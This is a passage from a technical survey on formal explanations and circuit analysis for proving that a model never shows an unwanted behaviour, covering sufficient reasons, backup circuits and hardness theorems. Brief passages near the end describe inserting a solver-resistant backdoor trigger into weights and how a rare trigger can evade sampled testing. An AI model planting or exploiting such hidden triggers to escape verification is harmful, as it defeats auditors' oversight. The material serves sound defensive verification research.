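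In the refusal filter from the first section, let B be the behaviour of answering a request that names the dangerous substance. Of the four such requests, the reason {1,2} rules out B on (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and the reason {1,3} also rules it out on (1,0,1). Neither reason covers the fourth, (1,0,0), which the filter answers.

### Covering the domain

To exclude B over a whole domain, the auditor needs enough reasons for "not B" that every input in the domain matches at least one. If an input matches none, B could still occur on that input even if all the reasons are correct.

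The collection doesn't have to contain every reason. Darwiche and Hirth discuss "covers", which are lists of irreducible conditions that together match exactly the inputs with a given output. In their example, the function "(X and Z) or (Y and not Z)", the conditions "X and Z" and "Y and not Z" form a cover. "X and Y" is a third irreducible condition, but every input that meets it already meets one of the other two. An assurance can therefore omit it, although a complete explanation of the decision when X, Y and Z are all on would have to include it as one of the reasons.

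Reasons also narrow down where a failure could be. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* states that every counterexample conflicts with every sufficient condition for the output, which it calls a duality between the two. In the filter, (1,0,0) conflicts with {1,2} on feature 2 and with {1,3} on feature 3. Any remaining instance of B must differ from each reason found so far on at least one feature that the reason fixes.

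The number of reasons a cover needs depends on the function. If a filter on 20-bit inputs refuses whenever any bit is on, twenty reasons, each fixing one bit, cover all 1,048,575 refusals. If the filter instead refuses when the number of ones is even and shows B when it is odd (the parity function), changing any single bit changes the output, so each reason must fix all 20 bits and covers only one string. Half of the 2^20 strings have an even number of ones, so covering the refusals takes 2^19 = 524,288 reasons, which amount to a list of the refused inputs.

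Parity is an extreme case, but text can also require a very large number of reasons. Suppose the requests of interest make up one in a million of all token strings of some length, and each reason fixes three tokens at particular positions, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each reason covers one string in 1.25 × 10^14, so a cover needs at least 125 million reasons. Adding a word at the start of a request would shift the three tokens, and the reason would no longer cover the request.

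Fixing exact values is even more limiting when inputs are continuous. In the small network from the first section, the reason {x1, x3} for (1,1,3) fixes x1 at 1 and x3 at 3. The inputs that match it form a line segment inside a cube, and no finite number of such segments can fill the cube. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces single values with sets of values. In the small network, this lets x1 range from 1 to 4 and x3 from 2 to 4. The worst case is (1,4,2), where h1 = 4 and h2 = 1, so both scores are 0 and the tie goes to class 1. The inflated reason covers 37.5% of the cube. Inflation doesn't help with parity, because a bit has only two values and allowing both is the same as freeing it.

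Constraints on the domain also make some reasons redundant. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) compares explanations by the inputs they cover, which drastically reduces a combinatorial number of explanations in one of its examples.

Facts about internals can shorten the list much further. A network could compute parity by combining the bits one at a time with XOR, and the last XOR node would be off for every even string. The single condition "the last node is off" would then cover all 524,288 even strings. But it almost restates the answer, as do the layer patterns close to the output in the previous section.

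### When nothing has to be fixed

The figure of 524,288 also depends on which strings count as possible. Suppose the sender adds a check bit that makes the number of ones even, and the declared domain contains only even strings. B then never occurs in the domain, so a reason for "not B" doesn't have to fix any bits, and the empty set alone replaces the whole list of reasons.

This holds in general and follows directly from the definition. When S is empty, the completion (x_S; z) is just z. The condition for sufficiency becomes

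f(z) does not show B, for every z in the domain,

which is the assurance itself. So B never occurs in a domain exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason for "not B". Every other set is then larger than necessary, so the empty set is the only minimal reason. There is also no contrastive reason, because no change within the domain produces B.

In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, the sufficient reason shrinks as the domain does. Their classifier picks class 1 when x1 is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. The input is (1,1,1), and the domain is every input within a given distance of it, measured here as the sum of the changes to the three features. They work out the reasons for a distance of 1 and for no limit, and the distances in between at which the reason changes follow from the formula.

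| Total change allowed | Minimal sufficient reason for class 1 |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | the empty set |
| more than 0.5, up to 2 | {x1} |
| more than 2 | {x1, x2, x3} |

At a distance of 0.5, the worst change lowers x1 to 0.5. Then 4·x1 = 2, which still equals x2 + x3. Any lower value of x1 flips the class, so x1 has to stay fixed if the domain is larger.

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) treats the first row as a special case. Its program looks for contrastive reasons, and the first call to the solver leaves every feature free. If the solver finds no input that changes the class, the program reports that the distance is too small and stops. The run produces no explanation, but this is the best result a safety auditor could get, because it means that no input within that distance changes the class.

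A complete assurance is therefore an ordinary verification result, and the corresponding sufficient reason is empty. The next section covers how much computation the check requires.

### What an explanation still adds

A sufficient condition on hidden neurons may make a proof shorter. Suppose the auditor wants to show that the small network never picks class 2 when x1 is at least 1 and x3 is at least 2. Under those conditions, h1 is at least 4 and h2 is at most 1, and whenever these two bounds hold, the score for class 1 is at least 0. The bounds are therefore a sufficient condition for class 1, and they split one search into two easy steps. The section on transformers covers whether this saves work in language models.

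Explanations add more when B does occur somewhere in the domain. A verifier then returns a counterexample, which doesn't show where the model is safe. A sufficient reason gives a condition under which B can't occur, and a developer may be able to enforce it. If class 2 is the unwanted output, a gate in front of the small network could admit only inputs with x1 at least 1 and x3 at least 2, and the network would then never produce class 2. But the gate would also reject harmless inputs such as (4,0,0), which the network puts in class 1.

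A reason can also reveal a fault on inputs that it doesn't cover. Darwiche and Hirth show this with a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features, which the decision should not depend on. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two minimal sufficient reasons, grades plus exam and grades plus hometown. The decision about Lisa is unbiased, since her grades and exam result would get her in whatever her sex or hometown. But the second reason is minimal, so grades alone are not enough, and there must be two applicants with good grades who differ only in hometown and get different decisions. Nancy and Heather are such a pair. Both failed the exam, and the college admits only Heather, who comes from a rich hometown.

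Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased if and only if some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. One such reason is enough to prove bias, but ruling bias out requires checking the reasons for every decision. Similarly, if a minimal reason for a refusal includes the request's polite tone, there must be another request whose refusal depends on tone. This inference requires a minimal reason, because other reasons may contain features that make no difference. If a refusal does depend on tone, either the model has a fault or the auditor's specification left out something that matters (the section on safety arguments discusses the difficulties of specifying harm).

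### Carrying a guarantee from a circuit to the model

An auditor might hope to verify a small circuit in place of the full model. This can work if the two are close enough. Let τ again be the tolerance, so that each of the circuit's logits is within τ of the model's on every input in the domain. Suppose the circuit gives a safe token the logit c_safe and an unsafe one the logit c_unsafe. In the worst case, the model's logit for the safe token is lower by τ and its logit for the unsafe token is higher by τ. So

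model's gap ≥ (c_safe − τ) − (c_unsafe + τ) = circuit's gap − 2τ.

If the circuit's gap is above 2τ, the safe token also leads in the model.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If a circuit's logits are 3.0 for the safe token and 1.6 for the unsafe one, the gap is 1.4. At worst the model's logits are 2.5 and 2.1, and the safe token still leads by 0.4. If the circuit's logits are 3.0 and 2.2, the gap is only 0.8. The model's could then be 2.5 and 2.7, which would put the unsafe token ahead, so the circuit's logits don't determine whether the model is safe on this input. If the unsafe token led by more than 1 in the circuit, it would lead in the model too, which would prove that B occurs.

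The factor of 2 applies when both logits can be off by the full tolerance at once. Hadad and colleagues' definition of an input-robust circuit also allows other measures of the difference. If τ limits the Euclidean distance between the two lists of logits, the two errors cannot both reach τ, and together they can change the gap by at most √2·τ. For a tolerance of 0.5, this limit is about 0.71 rather than 1, so a gap of 0.8 could not be reversed.

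The rule requires the tolerance to hold at every input in the domain, for the safe token and every unsafe alternative. An average difference of 0.5 over sampled prompts isn't enough. Because a reply has many tokens, the domain must also include the partial replies from which the model generates each next token.

It is also easy to overestimate how much work the circuit saves. The circuit may be small, but someone must first use the joint check from the previous section to prove that it stays within τ of the model, and that proof has to cover the full model over the whole domain. Using the circuit is worthwhile if its difference from the model is easier to bound than the gap itself, or if one certified circuit serves for several safety properties.

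The rule also doesn't identify the mechanism behind a safe output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a similar argument about margins to prove that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The guarantee could carry over to the model from any of them. This is harmless for ruling out B, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to remove B by deleting the circuit behind it.

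### Backup circuits

Suppose three components can each be on or off, and the model shows B when

B = (h1 and h2) or h3.

On some request, h1, h2 and h3 are all on. The auditor patches h1 and h2 to zero, sees that B persists, and correctly concludes that {h3} is a sufficient circuit for B. If the auditor then removes only h3 to eliminate B, the model still shows B because h1 and h2 are still on.

Testing the components one at a time is even more misleading, because no single removal makes any difference.

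| Removed | What is left | Does B occur? |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | h2, h3 | yes |
| h2 | h1, h3 | yes |
| h3 | h1, h2 | yes |
| h1, h2 | h3 | yes |
| h1, h3 | h2 | no |
| h2, h3 | h1 | no |

To remove B, the auditor needs a blocking set, and the minimal ones are {h1, h3} and {h2, h3}. Adolfi and colleagues define a "necessary circuit" the same way, as a set that shares a component with every sufficient circuit. They also describe it as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits have in common, which is not equivalent. Here the minimal sufficient circuits, {h3} and {h1, h2}, have no component in common, yet there are two minimal blocking sets.

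*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function as its running example. The example starts from the state (1,0,0), where only the first component is on and B is absent. The only minimal sufficient reason for B's absence is that the second and third components are both off. These two components also form one of the blocking sets, because when turning a component on can never stop B, the blocking sets are exactly the sets that guarantee "not B" when all their components are off.

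The paper also defines a stronger kind of contrastive reason, which guarantees the new output over a whole region. From (1,0,0), turning on the third component produces B whatever the values of the other two, while turning on the second produces B only if the first stays on. An auditor could read these as the conditions that would bring B back.

Language models have backups of this kind. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and gates that add up contributions. It shows that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, while the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour needs all of them. The reverse is true for AND gates. In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, removing one connection from an OR gate had little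 effect on the output. The OR gates almost always joined connections that served the same function, as expected of backups.

Most methods for finding circuits patch corrupted activations into a normal run. According to Chen and colleagues, these methods find at most part of an OR gate. The researchers added the reverse test, which restores normal activations in a corrupted run. Circuits found using both tests were about as faithful as the usual circuits of the same size, but removing them damaged the model's performance more than removing the usual ones, a difference that testing faithfulness alone would not have shown.

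*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how hard backup heads are to detect. Three of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads normally supply the name in this task, and earlier work had documented eight backups. The paper scores the other heads by the effect of removing them. When each head is removed on its own from the intact model, the ranking separates the backups from the rest only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When heads are scored by how much their effect grows once the three main heads are gone, the AUC rises to 0.94. The method requires knowing the main heads first, and it doesn't prove that no further backups exist.

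Researchers disagree about what some of these heads do. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that, in the language model Pythia-410M, a backup response grows as experimenters remove ten retrieval heads one by one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from counterweights, heads that already push against the output in the intact model. A counterweight isn't a second route to B, but removing one could strengthen B, so it would no longer be true that every removal weakens the behaviour.

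### From circuits to blocking sets and back

The first section described the duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons and showed that every sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive one. Huang and Marques-Silva sketch the argument for the converse. Suppose a set of fixed features includes at least one feature from every contrastive reason. Then the free features don't contain any complete contrastive reason, so no change to them can alter the output. The fixed set, called a hitting set, is therefore sufficient.

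The same holds for circuits. If a set of components includes at least one member of every sufficient circuit for B, removing the set leaves no sufficient circuit intact, so B stops. If the set misses a circuit, that circuit stays intact and B continues, provided that adding components to a sufficient circuit never breaks it (the monotonicity condition from the previous section). In the example, choosing one component from each of the circuits {h3} and {h1, h2} gives the blocking sets {h1, h3} and {h2, h3}. Applying the same procedure to the blocking sets gives back the two circuits.

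An incomplete search can still bound the size of a circuit, but it can't guarantee that a behaviour has been removed. Hadad and colleagues derive circuits from blocking sets. They remove up to three components at a time, collect the removals that break the behaviour, and compute the smallest set that hits them all. If they have missed some blocking sets, the result may be too small to be a valid circuit, but its size is still a correct lower bound. An auditor who wants to remove B derives blocking sets from circuits, so any circuit the search misses may still produce B after the removal. If the auditor has found only {h3}, for example, the smallest hitting set is {h3}, and removing it leaves B in place.

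The remedy also has to work on every request in the domain, and different requests may use different circuits. If h1 and h2 are never on together in the domain, removing h3 is enough after all. Either way, the auditor has to repeat the empty-reason check on the edited model to verify that it doesn't show B on any input in the domain. If the check succeeds, it doesn't matter how the auditor found the components to remove.

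### Are such explanations merely descriptive?

As an assurance becomes more complete, its explanation contains less. Once the assurance is complete, the reason is empty and the assurance rests entirely on the verifier. Before then, a reason describes the behaviour only in a region around one chosen input, and the next harmful request may lie outside that region.

Circuit explanations are also often not unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated candidate circuits in small networks and found several that reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one of its studies, setting neurons to zero led to completely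 different conclusions about them than replacing their values with resampled ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that explanations filed as evidence are not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis. Its circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which weighs against treating different circuits as versions of a single mechanism, an interpretation suggested by the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

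The case against starts with the fact that a proved sufficient reason covers inputs nobody has run. "The filter refuses every request that names the substance and asks for instructions" would be false if the filter answered a single such request, whereas new inputs can't make a description of past behaviour false. Proved reasons can also be combined until they cover a domain, a developer can enforce them with a gate, and a single one can expose bias in decisions about other people.

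If two different reasons are both sufficient, both guarantees are true, just as a theorem can have two correct proofs. An auditor who wants to exclude B therefore needs only one valid argument for each input. Removing B by cutting out its mechanism requires knowing about every alternative, so a single sufficient circuit is inadequate for that purpose, even if its sufficiency has been proved.

"Merely descriptive" is a fair label for a circuit that has passed tests only on sampled prompts, which currently includes most circuits in language models. A proved reason is better described as a conditional guarantee. Its value to the auditor depends on how many dangerous requests meet the condition and whether anyone can tell which ones do without running the model.

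## Hardness theorems for exact explanations

To prove that a network never shows B, an auditor has to check that the empty set is a sufficient reason for "not B". Barceló and colleagues proved that checking whether a given set is sufficient for a ReLU network's output is coNP-complete. Their proof uses the empty set, so the result covers the auditor's check. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every other problem in the class. No algorithm can therefore do the check quickly for all networks unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and the hardness results below assume this or similar conjectures unless otherwise noted.

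### Turning a formula into a network

The proof translates a problem already known to be hard into a question about networks. Take a Boolean formula, which combines yes/no variables with AND, OR and NOT. A solution is a choice of 0s and 1s that makes the formula true. ReLU neurons can compute each operation exactly:

NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x OR y = NOT (NOT x AND NOT y)

Any formula therefore becomes a network with the same output, and the translation is quick. Suppose the formula is

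(x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR NOT x2).

The three parts exclude (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) respectively, so the only solution is (1,1). A fourth part, (NOT x1 OR NOT x2), would exclude (1,1) and leave no solution.

Both formulas give networks that output 0 on the input (0,0). In the network for the longer formula, the empty set is a sufficient reason for this output, because no input produces a 1. In the network for the shorter formula it is not, because (1,1) does. In general, if the network outputs 0 on some input, the empty set suffices for that output exactly when the formula has no solution. A quick way to check sufficiency would thus be a quick way to recognise formulas without solutions, which is a coNP-complete problem. (Barceló and colleagues use the mirror image, in which the empty set suffices for output 1 when every assignment is a solution.)

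If output 1 is the unwanted behaviour B, each solution is a trigger for B. With two variables, an auditor can try all four inputs, but with 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 inputs.

### Short explanations are harder than assurances

Deciding whether a network's output has a sufficient reason with at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by reduction from a problem about formulas that are an OR of terms, each an AND of conditions. The task is to decide whether some set of at most k conditions from the last term is enough to make the whole formula true.

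Translating the formula directly into a network fails because the network can have a sufficient reason of size k that uses variables outside the last term. In the paper's example, k is 2, the last term is "x1 and x3 and x5", and another term is "x3 and x6". Fixing x3 and x6 guarantees output 1, so they form a sufficient reason of size 2, but x6 is not in the last term. The remedy is to make k + 1 versions of the formula, each with its own copies of the variables outside the last term, and join the versions with AND. A reason with only k features can't include a copied variable from every version, so in at least one version the conditions from the last term must guarantee the output by themselves.

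An assurance only requires checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason, which is a coNP question. The harder problem of finding a smallest sufficient reason matters only to someone who wants a short explanation.

Barceló and colleagues compared neural networks with two simpler kinds of model. In the table, "quick" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
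|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give output 1? | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P contains problems of counting the solutions to NP questions. For a linear classifier, one can rank the features by how strongly each supports the output and fix them in that order until they guarantee the output. For a decision tree, one can follow every branch that agrees with the fixed features and check whether they all end in the same class.

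The results for ReLU networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. (A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, whether or not it is in the class itself.) Depth may still make finer differences in difficulty. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a further conjecture and with limits on the size of the weights, finding a smallest change is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

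### Circuits, query by query

Adolfi and colleagues apply the same kind of analysis to network internals. They study multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of ReLU layers like those above, and treat each neuron as a component.

Deciding whether a network has a locally sufficient circuit with at most k neurons is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because running a proposed circuit once on the given input is enough to check it. It is in a lower complexity class than finding a small sufficient reason because the circuit only has to match the network on that input.

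The problem is NP-hard by reduction from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group of people contains k who all know each other. The reduction uses a network with an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is on only if both people's neurons are on, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on.

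For k = 3, the output needs three active pairs. A circuit of eight neurons can provide them only if it contains the input, the output, three people and the three pairs among them. Such a circuit exists exactly when three people all know each other. The network has four layers, and every connection has weight 0 or 1, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks with small weights.

A globally sufficient circuit must match the model's output on every input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a circuit exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their other results are similar.

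| Question | One input or a finite list | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: can at most k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Necessary circuit: do some k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Ablation: can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Clamping: can setting at most k neurons to a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
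| Patching: can activations copied into at most k neurons carry over another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting: how many sufficient circuits of limited size are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | quick | open |

To remove B despite backups, an auditor needs a necessary circuit, which is a blocking set. The set of all neurons is trivially a blocking set, but removing it destroys everything else the network does, so the auditor needs a small one, which is hard to find. Ablation has a weaker requirement, because the removal only has to change the intact network's output, but finding a small set that meets it is still NP-complete for a single input.

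The patching question could describe an attempt to induce refusals. An auditor records the model's activations on a request it refuses. The auditor then takes a list of requests the model currently answers and looks for a few neurons whose recorded values, when patched in, would make it refuse all of them. The theorem concerns the search for such a set of neurons. Testing a candidate set takes one patched run per request.

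Checking robustness, the property that backup components provide, is manageable if the group under suspicion is small, because the auditor can try every combination of removals. For a group of 20 neurons and one input, this takes at most 1,048,576 runs, however large the rest of the network is. Covering every input this way is feasible only if the network also has few input features.

Another quick query searches for gnostic neurons, whose activations are above a threshold on every input in one list and below it on every input in another. The lists could contain harmful and harmless requests, for example. The query only requires running the model on both lists and comparing the activations. It doesn't show that the neurons affect the output, but Adolfi and colleagues note that it would still be quick with a test of their effect added.

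### Small circuits, shallow networks and approximate answers

The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have 2^144, or about 2.2 × 10^43, subsets. Testing all of them at a billion a second would take roughly 7 × 10^26 years. Some problems with exponentially many candidates still have simple, fast algorithms. Adolfi and colleagues give the example of finding a minimum spanning tree, which connects a set of points using links with the least total length. Hardness proofs are needed to show that no comparable shortcut exists for circuits.

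Looking only for very small circuits reduces the work, but the exponent in the running time grows with the size of the circuit. There are about 481 million sets of 5 heads, which is feasible if each test is fast, but about 7.7 × 10^14 sets of 10. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, with a fixed exponent, even if it grows very fast with some parameter that stays small in practice. Under a standard conjecture, Adolfi and colleagues show that finding sufficient circuits is not fixed-parameter tractable, even when the circuit size, the depth, the largest weight and bias, and the numbers of input and output neurons are all small together. Limiting both the depth and the width helps, but only because it limits the size of the whole network.

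They also consider five kinds of approximation:

- a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons;
- a circuit within any chosen percentage of the smallest, with more computing time for smaller percentages;
- an algorithm that is always quick and wrong on only a small number of problem instances;
- an algorithm that is always quick and right with high probability;
- an algorithm that is always right and quick with high probability.

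They conclude that none of the five is possible in general for the smallest sufficient circuit, necessary circuit, ablation, clamping or patching. The result on percentages doesn't exclude a method that always finds a circuit at most, say, three times larger than necessary. For sufficient reasons over input features, they exclude every constant factor too. The next section covers approximate explanations.

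These results concern the size of an explanation, not whether its guarantee holds. A circuit with three times as many neurons as necessary can still match the model on every input, so failing to find the smallest one makes the explanation longer but doesn't weaken the assurance.

### Why the local/global gap matters for safety

Checking that a circuit matches the model on every input is much harder than checking that it matches on one. In the formula network from the start of this section, the last hidden neuron carries the formula's value to the output. Removing that neuron leaves a circuit that always outputs 0, which matches the full network on every input exactly when the formula has no solution. Confirming global sufficiency is therefore coNP-hard even when an auditor already has the circuit, while confirming local sufficiency takes one run.

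Suppose the network has 50 yes/no inputs, output 1 is B, and the formula has a single solution. The circuit without the last neuron agrees with the model on all but one of about 10^15 input combinations. A million random tests would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the exception. An auditor who trusted the circuit would conclude that the model never shows B, but anyone who knew the exception could use it to produce B at will.

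Adolfi and colleagues argue that the difference in complexity partly explains the interpretability illusions mentioned earlier. The difference explains why we can't expect a quick search to find globally sufficient circuits in general, but it doesn't show that any particular circuit found in a language model is an illusion.

The gap also affects which tools are available. An NP-complete question can be translated quickly into the question of whether a Boolean formula has a solution (SAT), and programmers have spent decades improving SAT solvers. A solver can therefore find a small locally sufficient circuit in a single query. The global version can't be translated quickly into a single SAT query unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

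### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues use binary search to find a quasi-minimal circuit and a neuron whose removal breaks it. They put the neurons in some order and consider the series of circuits left after removing the first neuron, the first two, and so on. The full network at one end of the series reproduces the output, and the empty circuit at the other end does not. The algorithm tests the circuit halfway between them, keeps the half of the series that has a working circuit at one end and a failing one at the other, and repeats. It stops when the working and failing circuits differ by a single neuron.

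For 144 attention heads, this takes eight tests. The result depends heavily on the order in which the search removes heads. Suppose one head alone produces the behaviour and the other 143 do nothing. If the search removes that head last, it returns a circuit of one head. If it removes that head first, every later circuit fails, so it returns all 144 heads and correctly reports that removing that first head breaks the behaviour.

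The auditor thus gets one component that certainly matters in the circuit, but doesn't learn whether the others do. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order by heuristics based on weights or gradients, which could make the circuit smaller but isn't guaranteed to. They give a similar quick algorithm for patching. Both algorithms work on a given input or list of inputs, and it is an open problem whether a quick method exists for every input.

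It is also open whether one can quickly find a subset-minimal circuit, of any size, that is locally sufficient. Greedy deletion doesn't guarantee one, as the XOR network showed.

### Restricting the domain

The theorems about "every input" allow every combination of feature values, but most combinations of pixels or tokens would never occur in ordinary use. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies how hard explanations are to compute when only realistic, or "in-distribution", inputs are considered, a restriction that might seem to make the task easier.

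Restricting the domain to realistic inputs can make questions about a model harder. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, x1, and ignores the rest, so that every question about it is easy on the full domain. If the realistic inputs are those that satisfy some complicated formula, then deciding whether the model ever outputs 1 on a realistic input means deciding whether the formula has a solution with x1 = 1, which is NP-complete. All the difficulty comes from the description of the domain. For a language model, the description would have to specify which strings count as realistic requests, perhaps using another neural network.

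Simas (2026) asks in *Less Is Harder Than More* which inputs one can remove from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. The remaining inputs form a global sufficient reason, as defined in the first section. If the domain contains every combination of input values, there is exactly one smallest such set, and it consists of every input that can change the decision for some fixed setting of the others. An auditor can therefore test the inputs one at a time, although each test is coNP-complete when a compact circuit describes the system.

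This simplicity is lost when some combinations of states cannot occur. If the only possible states of two sensors are (0,0) and (1,1), and they require different actions, either sensor alone is enough to determine the action. If all four states are possible, a particular sensor may be necessary. With restricted domains, the auditor therefore has to choose among alternative sets as well as check them, and Simas proves that finding one within a given size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

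Simas's experiment uses a trained digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks, with four possible values per block. On the 510 distinct held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to determine every prediction. On the full domain of 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) inputs, the smallest sufficient set has 15 blocks. For each of the four additional blocks, there are two inputs that differ in that block, agree on the original 11, and receive different predictions. The 11-block claim is correct for the held-out images, but an assurance that extended it to the full domain would be false.

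The larger audit was possible because the classifier has the structure of a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of allowed block values and gives one prediction. If two leaves give different predictions and their boxes overlap on all the retained blocks, those blocks can't determine the prediction. The audit could therefore compare pairs of leaves instead of searching billions of inputs. The inputs that expose the missing blocks don't have to look like digits, so their importance depends on whether the deployed system would accept them and whether anyone has a reason to send them.

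Simas also examines what happens when an auditor averages over the removed inputs. In one example, a controller has two hazard sensors and should brake in state 00 and steer in state 01. Without the second sensor, it can't tell the two states apart. Averaging each action's scores over both states gives braking 2 and steering 1, so the controller wrongly brakes in state 01. A clear winner after averaging therefore doesn't show that the removed input was unnecessary. The same objection applies to circuit tests that replace activations with their averages. Certifying a clear winner isn't easier either, because finding a small enough set of inputs that produces one is complete for a class that contains Σ₂ᵖ and is thought to be much larger.

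### Satisfiability for transformers

The networks considered so far have a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can process texts of different lengths. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a particular output. An encoder reads a whole sequence at once, unlike chat models, which generate replies one token at a time. If the particular output is B, the safety assurance is that no such input exists.

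They prove that the problem is undecidable for encoders in the form theorists usually study. No algorithm, however slow, can give the correct answer for every such encoder. The problem becomes decidable for quantized encoders, which use fixed-width numbers, as real computers do, but it can still be NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is the class of problems that ask whether a solution exists, where checking a proposed solution may take up to exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

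Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable, because an algorithm could in principle try all of the finitely many strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^9,398 strings of exactly 2,000 tokens. A counterexample is also a single prompt that an auditor can check by running the model, which puts the assurance back in coNP if the length limit is part of the problem. The undecidability result is therefore not an obstacle to an assurance such as "refuses every such request of up to 2,000 tokens", but it does count against a general method that covers inputs of any length.

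### From the worst case to trained networks

Hardness theorems describe how the computation needed for the worst instances grows as networks get larger. They don't establish how much computation a given network requires. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation of their framework and call for analyses that identify which features make a model hard to interpret in practice. There are three main reasons to think that trained networks could be easier to explain than the theorems suggest.

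SAT is NP-complete, but solvers work reasonably well on many practical formulas. Adolfi and colleagues therefore present translating local circuit problems into SAT as an opportunity. Hadad and colleagues have certified circuits in small image networks for the checks that involve infinitely many inputs (see the section on solver experiments).

Training could also produce networks whose structure makes sufficient circuits easier to find. The proofs use networks built by hand to encode cliques and formulas, which nobody trains a network to do. Adolfi and colleagues discuss redundancy as one example of helpful structure, since a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if there are many. But redundancy also creates many competing explanations, and an auditor who wants to remove B has to disable the backup circuits too.

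The third reason is that the proofs about circuits concern multi-layer perceptrons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results are relevant to neuron-level searches in language models because transformers contain such perceptrons. But the proofs don't directly establish how hard it is to search over attention heads, which are far fewer and individually far more complex than neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that the experiments so far fit the pessimistic reading. Circuits found by existing methods often fail to match the model on new inputs, contain unnecessary components, and vary with the task and the analysis settings, as one would expect if the methods were quick algorithms that find quasi-minimal circuits and miss the harder targets. Adolfi and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing a limit to how well heuristics can perform on intractable problems. They say people often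 underestimate this limit, and they conclude that the available evidence is against a helpful structure in trained networks.

That evidence is indirect, because a crude method can fail even on an easy problem. Unfaithful circuits therefore don't show that better ones would be hard to find. A more direct test would be to run exact solvers on circuit problems from trained networks of increasing size and measure how the running time grows. Adolfi and colleagues recommend studying learned weights for structure that separates tractable cases from intractable ones, and say that their results should not stop efforts to interpret models.

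Possible sabotage is a further reason to take the worst case seriously in safety work. Formulas can be translated into networks quickly, so someone with access to a model's weights could insert a trigger based on a formula that solvers can't handle. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a formula. An auditor who has to consider sabotage therefore can't rely on how easy typical networks are to verify.

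A developer can also design a system to be easier to verify. Simas shows that known decompositions and symmetries can bring an audit down to polynomial time, as the leaves of the decision tree did for the digit classifier. If a system computes its response from a chosen set of inputs and has no access to the others, those inputs are sufficient by construction, though some may be unnecessary. The hardness theorems apply when an auditor receives an arbitrary trained network and has to recover such a structure from its weights.

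## Theorems on approximate and probabilistic explanations

If an exact explanation takes too much computation, an auditor may use an approximate one instead. An explanation can be approximate in three ways, with very different consequences for safety. The refusal filter from the first section, f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), illustrates all three on the request (1,1,1), whose minimal sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}.

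The auditor could accept a larger explanation than necessary, such as {1,2,3}. It covers fewer requests than {1,2}, but it still guarantees a refusal on every request it covers, so the larger explanation is always acceptable for a safety assurance.

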